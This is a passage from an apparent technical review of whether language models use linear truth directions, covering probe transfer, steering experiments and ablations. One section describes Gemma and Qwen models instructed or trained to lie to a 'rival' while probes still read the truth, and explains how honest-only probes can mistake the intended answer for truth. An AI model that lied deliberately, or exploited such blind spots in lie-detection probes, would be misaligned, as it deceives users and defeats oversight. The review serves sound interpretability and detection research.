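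*Truth is Universal* separated a general truth direction from one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues later measured both across the model's layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general one for 9 percent. At layer 12, the layer analysed in *Truth is Universal*, each accounts for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more than the reversing one. The two directions found in *Truth is Universal* therefore seem to describe one stage of the model's processing.

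The researchers also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The resulting truth directions had little in common with the earlier ones, though different wordings of the question gave directions similar to one another. Probes trained on sums had carried over poorly to city facts without the question. Adding it made them carry over almost perfectly to single, negated and paired facts, but they still failed on counting. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting carry over to simple facts.

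The direction shared by arithmetic and geography may mark the model's coming reply rather than truth. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those found without any question. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, the transfer did not improve. The effect needs both parts, which together set the model up to reply "yes" or "no" at the token the probe reads. A direction that marks this reply could pass a verdict test without playing any part in inference.

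### Probes that do carry over

An earlier study had reached a more hopeful conclusion. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. They tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements worked on the negations, in Llama models of increasing ability:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
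|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They argue that the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found reflect the models more than the probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice and trivia questions, and on questions about a passage in the prompt. In one test, the model gave 20 answers to each trivia question. Overall, 55 percent of the answers were right, compared with 64 percent of those the probe accepted. The figures imply that only about 20 percent of the answers it rejected were right. Wrong worked examples earlier in the prompt barely changed the multiple-choice results, so the probe was responding to the last question and answer rather than the general reliability of the text.

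The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe can pass while missing most of what a probe trained on the new task would find. Even a score of 0.6 on five-city counting would pass. Both papers find transfer to "and" statements, and neither finds that it holds up on a task with a running tally, which Bao and colleagues did not test. The choice of layer may explain part of their difference on negation. Bao and colleagues read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues place in the middle of the transition, so a probe there may fail on some topics and succeed a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues suggest that transfer is weaker on hard benchmarks because of the steps the questions require. That is plausible, but those questions also differ from simple facts in subject, length and format.

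The "and" and "or" results come closest to inference, because the truth of the whole depends on the truth of its parts. However, a probe can succeed on them even if the model never works out the whole. For example, the last token might receive a 1 for each true half and a 0 for each false half, and the probe might read the sum. True "and" statements would then score 2 and false ones 0 or 1, while true "or" statements would score 1 or 2 and false ones 0. Within each kind, every true statement would score higher than every false one, so AUROC, which uses no cut-off, would be perfect. Applying the same cut-off to both kinds would be a better test. If the model works out the whole, a statement with one true half should fall on the false side when the word is "and" and on the true side when it is "or".

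### Can shared and separate directions exist together?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model may have a common truth direction even when a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another, because the probe may have picked up a mixture of general and specific directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, including the changed answers, so some direction separates true from false in all of them.

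They also show that the angle between two probes can mislead. Suppose one probe reads activations along (1, 3) and another along (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. But if the second number hardly varies in real activations, both probes rank statements by the first number and agree almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

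$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explains 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The low cosines Poulis and colleagues report are therefore weaker evidence of separate directions than their transfer scores.

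A probe trained on both facts and conclusions has the opposite weakness, since it can succeed even if the model has no shared truth value for them. Suppose a model marks the truth of facts along $u$ and the truth of sums along a perpendicular direction $v$, and neither truth value affects the activation along the other direction. A probe along $u + v$ then classifies both, although the model may have no component that reads the two values together. Ying and colleagues consider such a mixture a possible reason why steering along their general direction made factual answers slightly worse. A probe trained on facts alone that succeeds on conclusions is therefore better evidence that premises and conclusions share a truth value than a successful probe trained on both.

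Truth directions also often differ when the model has nothing to work out. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found different directions for different relations, such as mother tongue and manufacturer, in 14 small models, but left testing truths that a model must compute for later work. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes get worse when only the presentation of a statement changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes for whether a model's own answer is correct mostly fail on new tasks. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) finds a strong truth signal in written reasoning, but it is mixed with information about the kind of step, such as planning or recalling a fact. A difference between the directions for facts and for conclusions would therefore mean little unless it were larger than the difference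 between the directions for two kinds of facts.

### When the premises come first

A conclusion follows its premises, while most truth probes learn from statements that stand alone. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a preceding passage moves the truth representation of a single statement. They told four models to support the statement in one run and to refute it in another, then labelled whichever run was correct as "true". Subtracting the activation in the false run from that in the true run gives a truth vector $v$. With $v_c$ for the vector with context and $v_n$ for the one without, they computed

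$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_n\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_n\|^2}$$

The angle $\theta$ measures how far the context turns the vector, and $r$ is above 1 if the context pushes true and false further apart. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers. They came closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, but never coincided, and in some cases they moved apart again in later layers.

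Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages turned it no further than irrelevant text. Agreeing passages increased the separation more, with an $r$ of 1.34 compared with 1.20 for contradicting passages. In Mistral's last layer, $r$ stayed close to 1 for both.

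These results suggest fitting the truth direction for the Tarn experiment on statements that come after a passage, and looking in the middle layers first. They do not show that the model uses a premise. Adarsh and colleagues call their analysis correlational, and neither measure consistently tracked the change in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". Both vectors also include the instruction to support or refute, so some of their agreement in the middle layers may come from the instruction rather than truth.

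### Reading the path across layers

If a model's representation of a conclusion's truth develops over many layers, a probe at one layer may capture too little of it. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) feed the changes between layers, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, for every token in turn to a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. They train it to tell right answers from wrong ones on one benchmark, then test it on others.

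After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the classifier averaged 79.3 percent on eight other benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, while a linear probe at the middle layer averaged 70.5 percent. The classifier's average fell to 70.4 percent when it was restricted to one layer and to 73.2 percent when it ignored the order of the changes, so depth and order both carry information. The linear probe did better in some cases. After training on CommonsenseQA, for example, it scored 71.7 percent on ARC-Challenge, and the classifier scored 60.9 percent.

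The 8.8-point lead shrinks to about 4 points without BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The classifier scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1 percent after training on BoolQ itself, which is odd and needs an explanation. It is also uncertain whether the changes between layers produce the lead, since the same network did better on average, at 83.6 percent, with the activations themselves. The changes worked better after training on another benchmark, OpenBookQA.

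Damirchi and colleagues describe the signal as a mark of valid reasoning, but they label only whether an answer is correct, and a model can recall a correct answer without reasoning. Their classifier also has nearly five million parameters, so it could combine partial results that the language model never combines. They propose changing individual attention heads and layers and measuring the effect on the classifier's score. This would locate the parts of the model that produce the signal, but it would not show whether the model uses it.

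## Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) is the best-known attempt to show that a model uses its truth direction. They pushed the activations of false statements towards the true side, and the model then labelled many of those statements TRUE. Many later steering experiments on truth follow their design. The revised version, published in 2024, has slightly different figures.

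### Finding the activations to change

LLaMA-2-13B, the main model in these experiments, has 40 layers and produces an activation for every token at each layer. Marks and Tegmark used a method called activation patching to find out which of these activations matter. They gave the model two labelled examples, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE), followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the activation of one token at one layer with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

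Replacing activations changed the model's answer in three places. At the city's name, the replacement presumably made the model treat the city as Toronto. At the last token of the prompt, it carried over the answer itself, since converting those activations directly into words gives "true" and "TRUE". The third place, between these two, was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, even though these tokens are the same in both runs. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model stores the truth of the whole statement there. For LLaMA-2-13B, they located this storage in layers 8 to 14.

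Patching alone cannot confirm the hypothesis, because it replaces the entire vector. The activation at the full stop may encode both that the city is Toronto and that the statement is true. Pushing the activation along a single direction changes much less. The location of the information also varies between models. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 stores information at the full stop for statements about cities but not about Spanish words.

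### The push

In their main experiment, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with several labelled statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'aire' means 'silver'", labelled FALSE. The prompt ended with an unlabelled statement, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'", followed by "This statement is:". The truth direction came from statements about cities and their negations, so a direction that encoded only geography should not have worked.

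They scaled each direction so that one step takes the average false statement to the average true one, as judged by the probe. The difference-in-means direction already has the right length, since adding $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ to the false average $\mu^-$ gives the true average $\mu^+$. The weights $w$ of a logistic-regression probe, the fitted kind with a weight for each number in the activation, need rescaling:

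$$\theta = \frac{w\cdot(\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{w\cdot w}\; w$$

They added $\theta$ at two tokens at the end of the last statement, in every layer of the range they had identified by patching. To make true statements look false, they subtracted it instead.

Each layer adds its own contribution to the vector it receives and passes the sum on, so adding one step at each of seven layers can move the activation by as much as seven steps, unless the layers in between counteract the additions. The edited activation may therefore lie well outside the range that ordinary true statements occupy.

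### The normalised indirect effect

Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The researchers average it over true statements ($D^+$), over false statements ($D^-$), and over false statements after the push ($D^-_*$). The normalised indirect effect is the share of the gap that the push closes:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

Suppose the model gives true statements an 80 percent probability of TRUE and a 20 percent probability of FALSE, so $D^+ = 0.6$. For false statements the probabilities are 30 and 70 percent, so $D^- = -0.4$. If the push raises the difference for false statements to 0.45, the effect is (0.45 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels the pushed false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For the opposite push, the formula swaps the roles of true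 and false.

An effect of 0.85 could mean that every statement moved most of the way, or that 85 percent of them moved all the way and the rest not at all. The effect can also exceed 1. In the first version of the paper, subtracting the direction made the older LLaMA-13B go from labelling true statements TRUE with 77 percent probability to labelling them FALSE with 92 percent. That is an effect of 1.41, which means the model favoured FALSE more strongly for these true statements than for statements that were actually false.

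### Why equally good probes steer differently

The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-13B.

| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the first row on the same model with new software and got 0.88 and 0.98. So the original numbers were not the result of a coding error, but this repetition doesn't show whether other models behave the same way.

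The methods in the first two rows classify statements about equally well, but steering with the difference in means works far better. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to how logistic regression handles other properties. Suppose true statements average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), and each statement also has an amount $f$ of an unrelated property, which adds $(f, f)$ to its activation. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels $f$ and gives every true statement a score of 2 and every false one −2. Logistic regression optimizes for weights like these. The difference in means is (4, 0), because $f$ averages out.

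The formula above rescales the logistic-regression step to (2, −2). This step moves the average false statement from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), which the probe scores as 2, the same as a true statement. But the first number has moved only halfway to the true average, and the second has changed when it should have stayed at 0. If the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B read truth exactly as this kind of probe does, the logistic-regression and difference-in-means steps would have the same effect. The difference-in-means step works much better, so those layers probably read truth differently.

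*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a related problem with probes for people's birth years. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour directions the model does not use.

But the difference in means had the weakest effect on outputs when *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe across 48 combinations of model and dataset. The method from *Truth is Universal* was among the strongest. How well a direction steers evidently depends on the model, the data and the size of the intervention, so a weak result with one setup is poor evidence that a model doesn't use its representation of truth.

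### A direction from likely text

For the last row of the table, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate ordinary text, most of it web-like fragments that state no fact. They ended each passage with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a direction. This direction classifies true and false statements poorly, yet it had about four-fifths of the truth direction's effect on false statements and more than half of its effect on true ones.

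A poor classifier can steer well for the same sort of reason that a good one can steer badly. Suppose the later layers read truth from the first number, which is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. The likely-text direction is (3, 6), and the second number varies between −10 and 10 independently of truth. In the probe's score, $3x + 6y$, the first number contributes 6 or −6, while the second contributes anything from −60 to 60, so the probe does little better than guessing. But adding (3, 6) to a false statement's activation raises the first number from −2 to 1, three-quarters of the way to the value for true statements.

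If this is what happens in the model, the likely-text direction works because it partly captures truth. That would be unsurprising, because the most likely way to finish a sentence is often the correct one, and a difference in means picks up everything that differs on average. The first version of the paper partly supports this reading. A logistic-regression direction from the same text, which should focus on what best separates likely from unlikely endings, had almost no effect (0.05 and 0.06).

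But the Spanish test also allows the opposite explanation, that the truth direction works because it partly captures likelihood. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of a word pair and the probability of its text correlate at 0.95, so a model could label the pairs well by checking whether the English word was the one it expected. Pushing the statement about "uno" along either direction might then lead the model to treat "floor" as an expected word without treating the statement as true.

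Negated pairs would help separate these explanations. "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" is false, but it ends in the word the model predicts. For such statements, truth and likelihood correlate at −0.89. If the whole prompt used negated statements, a direction that worked through likelihood should lose its effect or push the answer the wrong way, while a truth direction should still push false statements towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark averaged their effects over affirmative pairs only.

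In the first version, they took the smaller effect of the likely-text direction as a sign that models represent more than the difference between probable and improbable text. That is reasonable, because the truth direction had a larger effect and was built from city statements and their negations, for which likelihood and truth often don't match. But the result undermines the inference from "adding this direction makes the model say TRUE" to "this direction encodes truth". The relevant figure is the truth direction's advantage over a direction built from something else, which is 0.15 for false statements and 0.43 for true ones.

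### Many directions that flip the answer

If several quite different directions all make a model say TRUE, the success of any one of them says even less about what it encodes. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for such directions on purpose. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then used gradient descent, the method that trains the models themselves, to find vectors that met three goals:

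- Adding the vector to a false statement's activations should produce "Yes".
- Ablating it from a true statement's activations, at every layer and token, should produce "No".
- Ablating it should leave the model's replies to general instructions almost unchanged.

For each model, they looked for sets of one to five mutually perpendicular vectors. Each set defines a "cone", which contains every weighted sum of its vectors with no negative weights. They drew 64 random vectors from each cone and measured how often each one made the model switch its answer. The table gives the average percentage of answers that switched.

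| Model | 1 vector | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, at least five perpendicular directions can flip the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, only one vector in each set noticeably overlapped with the difference-in-means direction, with a cosine of at most 0.23, and the others were almost exactly perpendicular to it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the directions may correspond to different components of factual reasoning, such as certainty or modality, but they have not worked out what any single one means.

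A simpler interpretation is that there are many ways to make a model say "Yes". The search selected vectors for changing the answer, regardless of whether they changed the model's representation of the fact or only its reply. The most effective vectors were at the last token of the prompt, 60 to 75 percent of the way through the layers. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, the model holds its answer at the last token, whereas they steered the model at the end of the statement, in the first 14 of 40 layers.

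The third goal does not rule out an answer bias either. The general instructions were for tasks such as summarising and rewriting, so a vector that favoured "Yes" only on yes-or-no questions would still have met it. On these instructions, the average divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the ablation was 0.026 to 0.045 in the four models for which Yu and colleagues report it, well below their limit of 0.1.

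A bias towards "No" could explain the ablation results, although they look like stronger evidence because taking something away cannot simply insert a "No". The experimenters allowed only the two answers, so a model that had lost all information about truth would still have to choose one. If it leaned towards "No" when uncertain, its answer to every true statement would switch. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". It would be useful to check whether the ablated model still gives different probabilities to true and false statements.

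When the edited models could answer with any word, they sometimes said "Sí" or "Nein". So the vectors probably act on something more general than two English words, but that could be agreement and disagreement just as easily as truth and falsehood.

### Later models

Adarsh and colleagues also steered their four models along difference-in-means directions. This switched the label in 98 to 100 percent of cases in Mistral-Nemo 12B and SmolLM3 3B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 100 percent on everything except one set of political claims, where it was 71 percent. In Qwen3 4B, rates ranged from 45 to 100 percent without a passage in the prompt and from 11 to 100 percent with one. These are best-case figures because they come from the layer and strength that produced the most switches on each dataset. The researchers also told the models in the prompt which side to take, so a switch may show only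 that steering can override an instruction.

These experiments extend the original result to newer models, but only to small open ones. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 date from 2025, and results on models with 4 or 12 billion parameters are weak evidence about the much larger systems of 2026. Ying and colleagues found that steering the larger Llama 3.3 70B along a general truth direction slightly hurt its answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth worked better, making the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A preference for "TRUE" could not produce that improvement, because it would favour correct and incorrect answers alike.

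Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied the mechanism that produces the verdict. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute, such as the name of a country. They then set a single neuron in Llama 3 8B to its value on the partner statement. This removed 53 percent of the model's combined preference for the correct labels. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, swapping the values of two neurons removed 54 to 57 percent.

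The Llama neuron raises the scores of words such as "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "False", so over half of the verdict passes through a component that directly promotes one answer word over another. A push along the truth direction at an earlier layer could have most of its effect by activating this neuron. Other components may still use the truth value for other purposes, but an experiment that measures only the label would not detect them.

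### Truth or a bias towards "TRUE"

A simple model of the verdict shows why these results are ambiguous. Let $t$ be 1 for a statement that the model represents as true and −1 for one that it represents as false, and let $b$ be the model's general preference for the word TRUE:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})} = 2t + b$$

Changing $t$ from −1 to 1 raises the left side by 4, and so does raising $b$ by 4 while leaving $t$ alone. In either case, the model labels the false statement TRUE with the same confidence as a true one, and the normalised indirect effect is 1.

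Marks and Tegmark have some evidence against the crudest kind of bias. They measured the truth direction on bare statements, with no examples or question, so the direction is unlikely to be just a reply the model had prepared. They also changed the activations at the end of the statement, several tokens before the answer, so the information still had to pass from there to later tokens. Yu and colleagues have neither safeguard, because they fitted their vectors directly to the answers and found that the vectors worked best at the last token.

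Researchers can test for a bias by asking steered models about an unrelated topic. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports such a test, though its experiments steered models along directions for concepts rather than truth. Steering mostly did not make the models say "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The exceptions were one question for each model, with "yes" rates of 23 percent for a Qwen model and 11 percent for a Llama model. But the steered models said "yes" far more often to absurd questions closer to the topic of the experiment. A bias can be confined to similar questions, so asking about copper may miss a bias that affects all statements about Spanish words.

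Another control is to reverse the question. After pushing a false statement towards true, the experimenter can ask, "Is this statement false?" The model should answer "no" if it now represents the statement as true, and "yes" if the push only made it more likely to agree. But a model that uses its truth representation only when asked whether a statement is true would also pass.

All of the label-switching experiments here are therefore verdict tests. They show that models can use something close to a truth value to produce the label, and that experimenters can control that value. To find out whether models also use the value in reasoning, experimenters need an inference test, in which they intervene on a premise.

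## Truth values that can be read out but barely change the answer

Pushing activations along a truth direction can make a model call false statements true. In some other experiments, a probe reads out a truth value without error, but pushing along its direction changes almost none of the model's answers. The model may not use the value. But the probe may also have found a direction that later layers do not use, or the push may have come after the model had already used the value.

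### A bit the model has to work out

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu had models play a game about a secret bit. The model should tell an ally the bit's true value and a rival the false one, and the prompt identifies which of them is asking. In the simple version, the prompt includes the bit's value. In the harder version, the model must infer it from a comparison. For example, if the bit is 1 when queue P holds fewer items than queue Q and 0 otherwise, and P holds 74 items while Q holds 21, then the bit is 0.

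Some prompts have "more" in place of "fewer", and either queue can be the longer one:

| Longer queue | The bit is 1 if P holds | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| P | more | 1 |
| P | fewer | 0 |
| Q | more | 0 |
| Q | fewer | 1 |

Knowing only which queue is longer, or only the rule, gives no information about the bit. No weighted sum of the two facts separates the ones from the zeros either, so a linear probe cannot predict the bit just by adding them, as it could with "and" statements.

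Jayabahu ran this version on the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B and instructed it to lie to rivals. At layers 8 and 16, probes read both facts perfectly, but a probe for the bit did about as well as guessing. At layer 24 and every later layer tested, including layer 32, the probe for the bit had an AUROC of 1. When Jayabahu trained the probe on two kinds of story and tested it on two others, it still scored 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. The bit becomes readable well after the two facts do, which suggests that the model computes it. The direction for a stated bit did not carry over reliably to the inferred bit, where its score fell as low as 0.28 in one model, worse than guessing.

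The instructed model gave allies the right answer only 73 percent of the time. The perfect probe score comes from prompts with rivals, so we don't know whether the bit was also readable when the model got an ally's question wrong.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

If the bit is 1, the model should answer 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" trained on ally prompts gets exactly the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The training data can't show whether the probe has learned the true bit or the prescribed answer.

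With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer always differ, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Its AUROC for truth is 1 if it follows truth and 0 if it follows the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train Gemma 2 9B on the stated-bit version until it lied to every rival. At its last layer, probes trained on allies averaged 0.006 as truth detectors on rival prompts. Probes trained on allies and rivals together scored 1, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the rival labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompts assigned letters to the two values at random, so the probes could not succeed by detecting the letter the model was about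 to write.

The same ambiguity affects any truth probe whose training examples all come from honest answers. If the model always says what is true, a direction for "true" and a direction for "what the model is about to answer" fit the labels equally well.

### Which direction moves the answer?

Jayabahu then steered the models at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In the model trained to lie, pushing along the mixed direction (the one from allies and rivals together) at layer 32 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The pushes were up to 1.35 times the typical activation length. This result covers only the stated bit, because reinforcement learning never produced a model that played the inferred-bit game properly.

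The table compares the mixed direction with the direction from allies alone, using only prompts with a rival and a bit of 1. Each entry is the percentage of truthful answers after a push towards 1, minus the percentage after an equally strong push towards 0. The pushes were about a quarter to a half of the typical activation length.

| Model and task | Layer | Mixed direction | Ally-only direction |
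|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to lie, stated bit | 24 | 42.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to lie, stated bit | 32 | 12.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained to lie, stated bit | 32 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, inferred bit | 32 | −0.4 | 3.7 |

In every row, the direction that reads truth better has less effect on the answer. The first two rows show that the effect also depends on the layer. At layer 24, the mixed direction has a large effect, and stronger pushes along either direction control the answer completely. At layer 40, neither direction has much effect. The later layers may contain a copy of the bit that a probe can still read but the model no longer needs.

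The last row is the most relevant to reasoning because the model had to infer the bit. But it is also the least certain, because Jayabahu's records don't make clear whether the steered model was the one instructed to lie or the one trained to lie.

All these runs applied the same push to every prompt, and Jayabahu warns that such a push cannot separate a bias towards one answer from real use of the bit. If a push towards 1 only makes the answer "1" more likely, the model is truthful more often when the bit is 1 and less often when it is 0. A push that changes a bit the model uses also moves these two rates in opposite directions. The inferred-bit runs with the ally-only direction showed this pattern, so they fit both explanations.

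### Small changes in factual recall

Ying and colleagues measured a different kind of answer. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Before and after steering, they computed

$$\text{diff} = \log P(a^+) - \log P(a^-)$$

and reported the change. A positive change means that the model distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one more sharply.

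To get general truth directions, they first trained probes on several kinds of truth together. They then removed those directions and trained probes on each kind separately, using what was left, to get directions specific to one domain. They ran the steering on Llama 3.1 8B, not on the 70-billion-parameter model in their main probing experiments.

Most of the domain-specific directions helped, with an average change of +0.05, while the general direction had an average change of −0.07. If the correct answer started out three times as probable as the wrong one, the first change would raise that ratio to about 3.15 and the second would lower it to about 2.80. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering did very little on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions made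 the wrong answer less probable and left the probability of the correct answer about the same.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt answers even more. This explanation is plausible, so the negative result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use its representation of truth in factual recall. The positive result is also weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers, and many kinds of disturbance could shift the odds by 5 percent.

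### Causal direction and yes/no answers

A truth value may also fail to reach the answer when no one intervenes on the model. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They trained a linear probe only on stories that agree with common sense. On 80 stories that contradict it, the probe recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of eight models, which ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The models themselves gave that answer 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

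The gap depends on the format of the question. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 26.3 percent of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8 percent of the time when asked to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The model can evidently use the information in the story. Perhaps it treats the first question as being about the real world, where smoking does cause cancer. So in steering experiments, a direction with no effect on one question might well affect another.

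Ding and Zhang note that the answer was partly confounded with the format of the question, so the probe may have relied partly on the format. They built cleaner items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these items, the probe and the model's own answers were both always right in Qwen 2.5 14B. This supports the claim that the model represents causal direction, but shows no gap between what it represents and what it answers.

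Ding and Zhang tested for use in three ways, all at layer 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B, near the model's output:

- They paired prompts that ask whether A causes B with prompts that ask whether B causes A, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed. Removing the causal direction eliminated 96.3 percent of the difference. Removing a direction built from nonsense stories eliminated 31.7 percent, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.
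- They changed only the value along the causal direction. This moved the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- They took 42 questions that the model got wrong and replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a matching common-sense story. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the direction from the differences between such pairs, so removing it takes away much of what distinguishes them. The third result may be copying, because the activation just before the answer already contains the donor story's answer. Importing answers at random would correct about half of the yes-or-no questions that the model always gets wrong. The second test changes the least and comes closest to measuring whether this direction controls the answer, and it showed no detectable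 effect.

### When an ablation changes nothing

Ablation can test whether a model uses a truth value, because removing information the model needs should make its answers worse. Jayabahu removed the truth direction from Gemma's activations, and the model's answers to allies stayed the same. But a newly trained probe could still read the truth value perfectly from what was left. The ablation had removed one direction but not the information, so the unchanged answers don't show whether the model uses the truth value.

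Removing up to eight directions lowered the new probe's score at layer 32 to between 0.59 and 0.61, while probes for randomly shuffled labels could reach about 0.58. Chance is above 0.5 because the measure counts a reversed ranking as a success. The model still answered every ally truthfully, but this result is inconclusive. The model may no longer have needed the bit at this layer, may have used the little that was left, or may have read the bit in a way that a linear probe cannot.

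Even when an ablation completely removes the signal from one component, other components can make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair in the neurons that drive true-or-false verdicts. They found components that already work against the verdict in the undamaged model, which they call counterweights. When an experimenter weakens the main neuron's signal, the counterweight opposes the verdict less, so the verdict falls by less than expected. This differs from the common picture of self-repair, in which backup components switch on after the damage.

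Suppose a neuron adds 6 to the model's preference for the correct label, and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2, leaving 4. If removing the neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's response, the preference falls by 4, and an experimenter who ignored the counterweight would underestimate the neuron's own contribution by a third. To hide that contribution completely, the counterweight would have to cancel all of it, and then the pair would have no net effect on the label in the intact model either. Spare copies of the signal can hide more, since three of the four models have two main neurons, and after the researchers changed one, the other still carried its own share of the signal.

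To measure this, Ahmad and colleagues treated each ablation as a dose. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a statement, $m$ the midpoint between that activation and the one on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $v$ the value the experimenter sets. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

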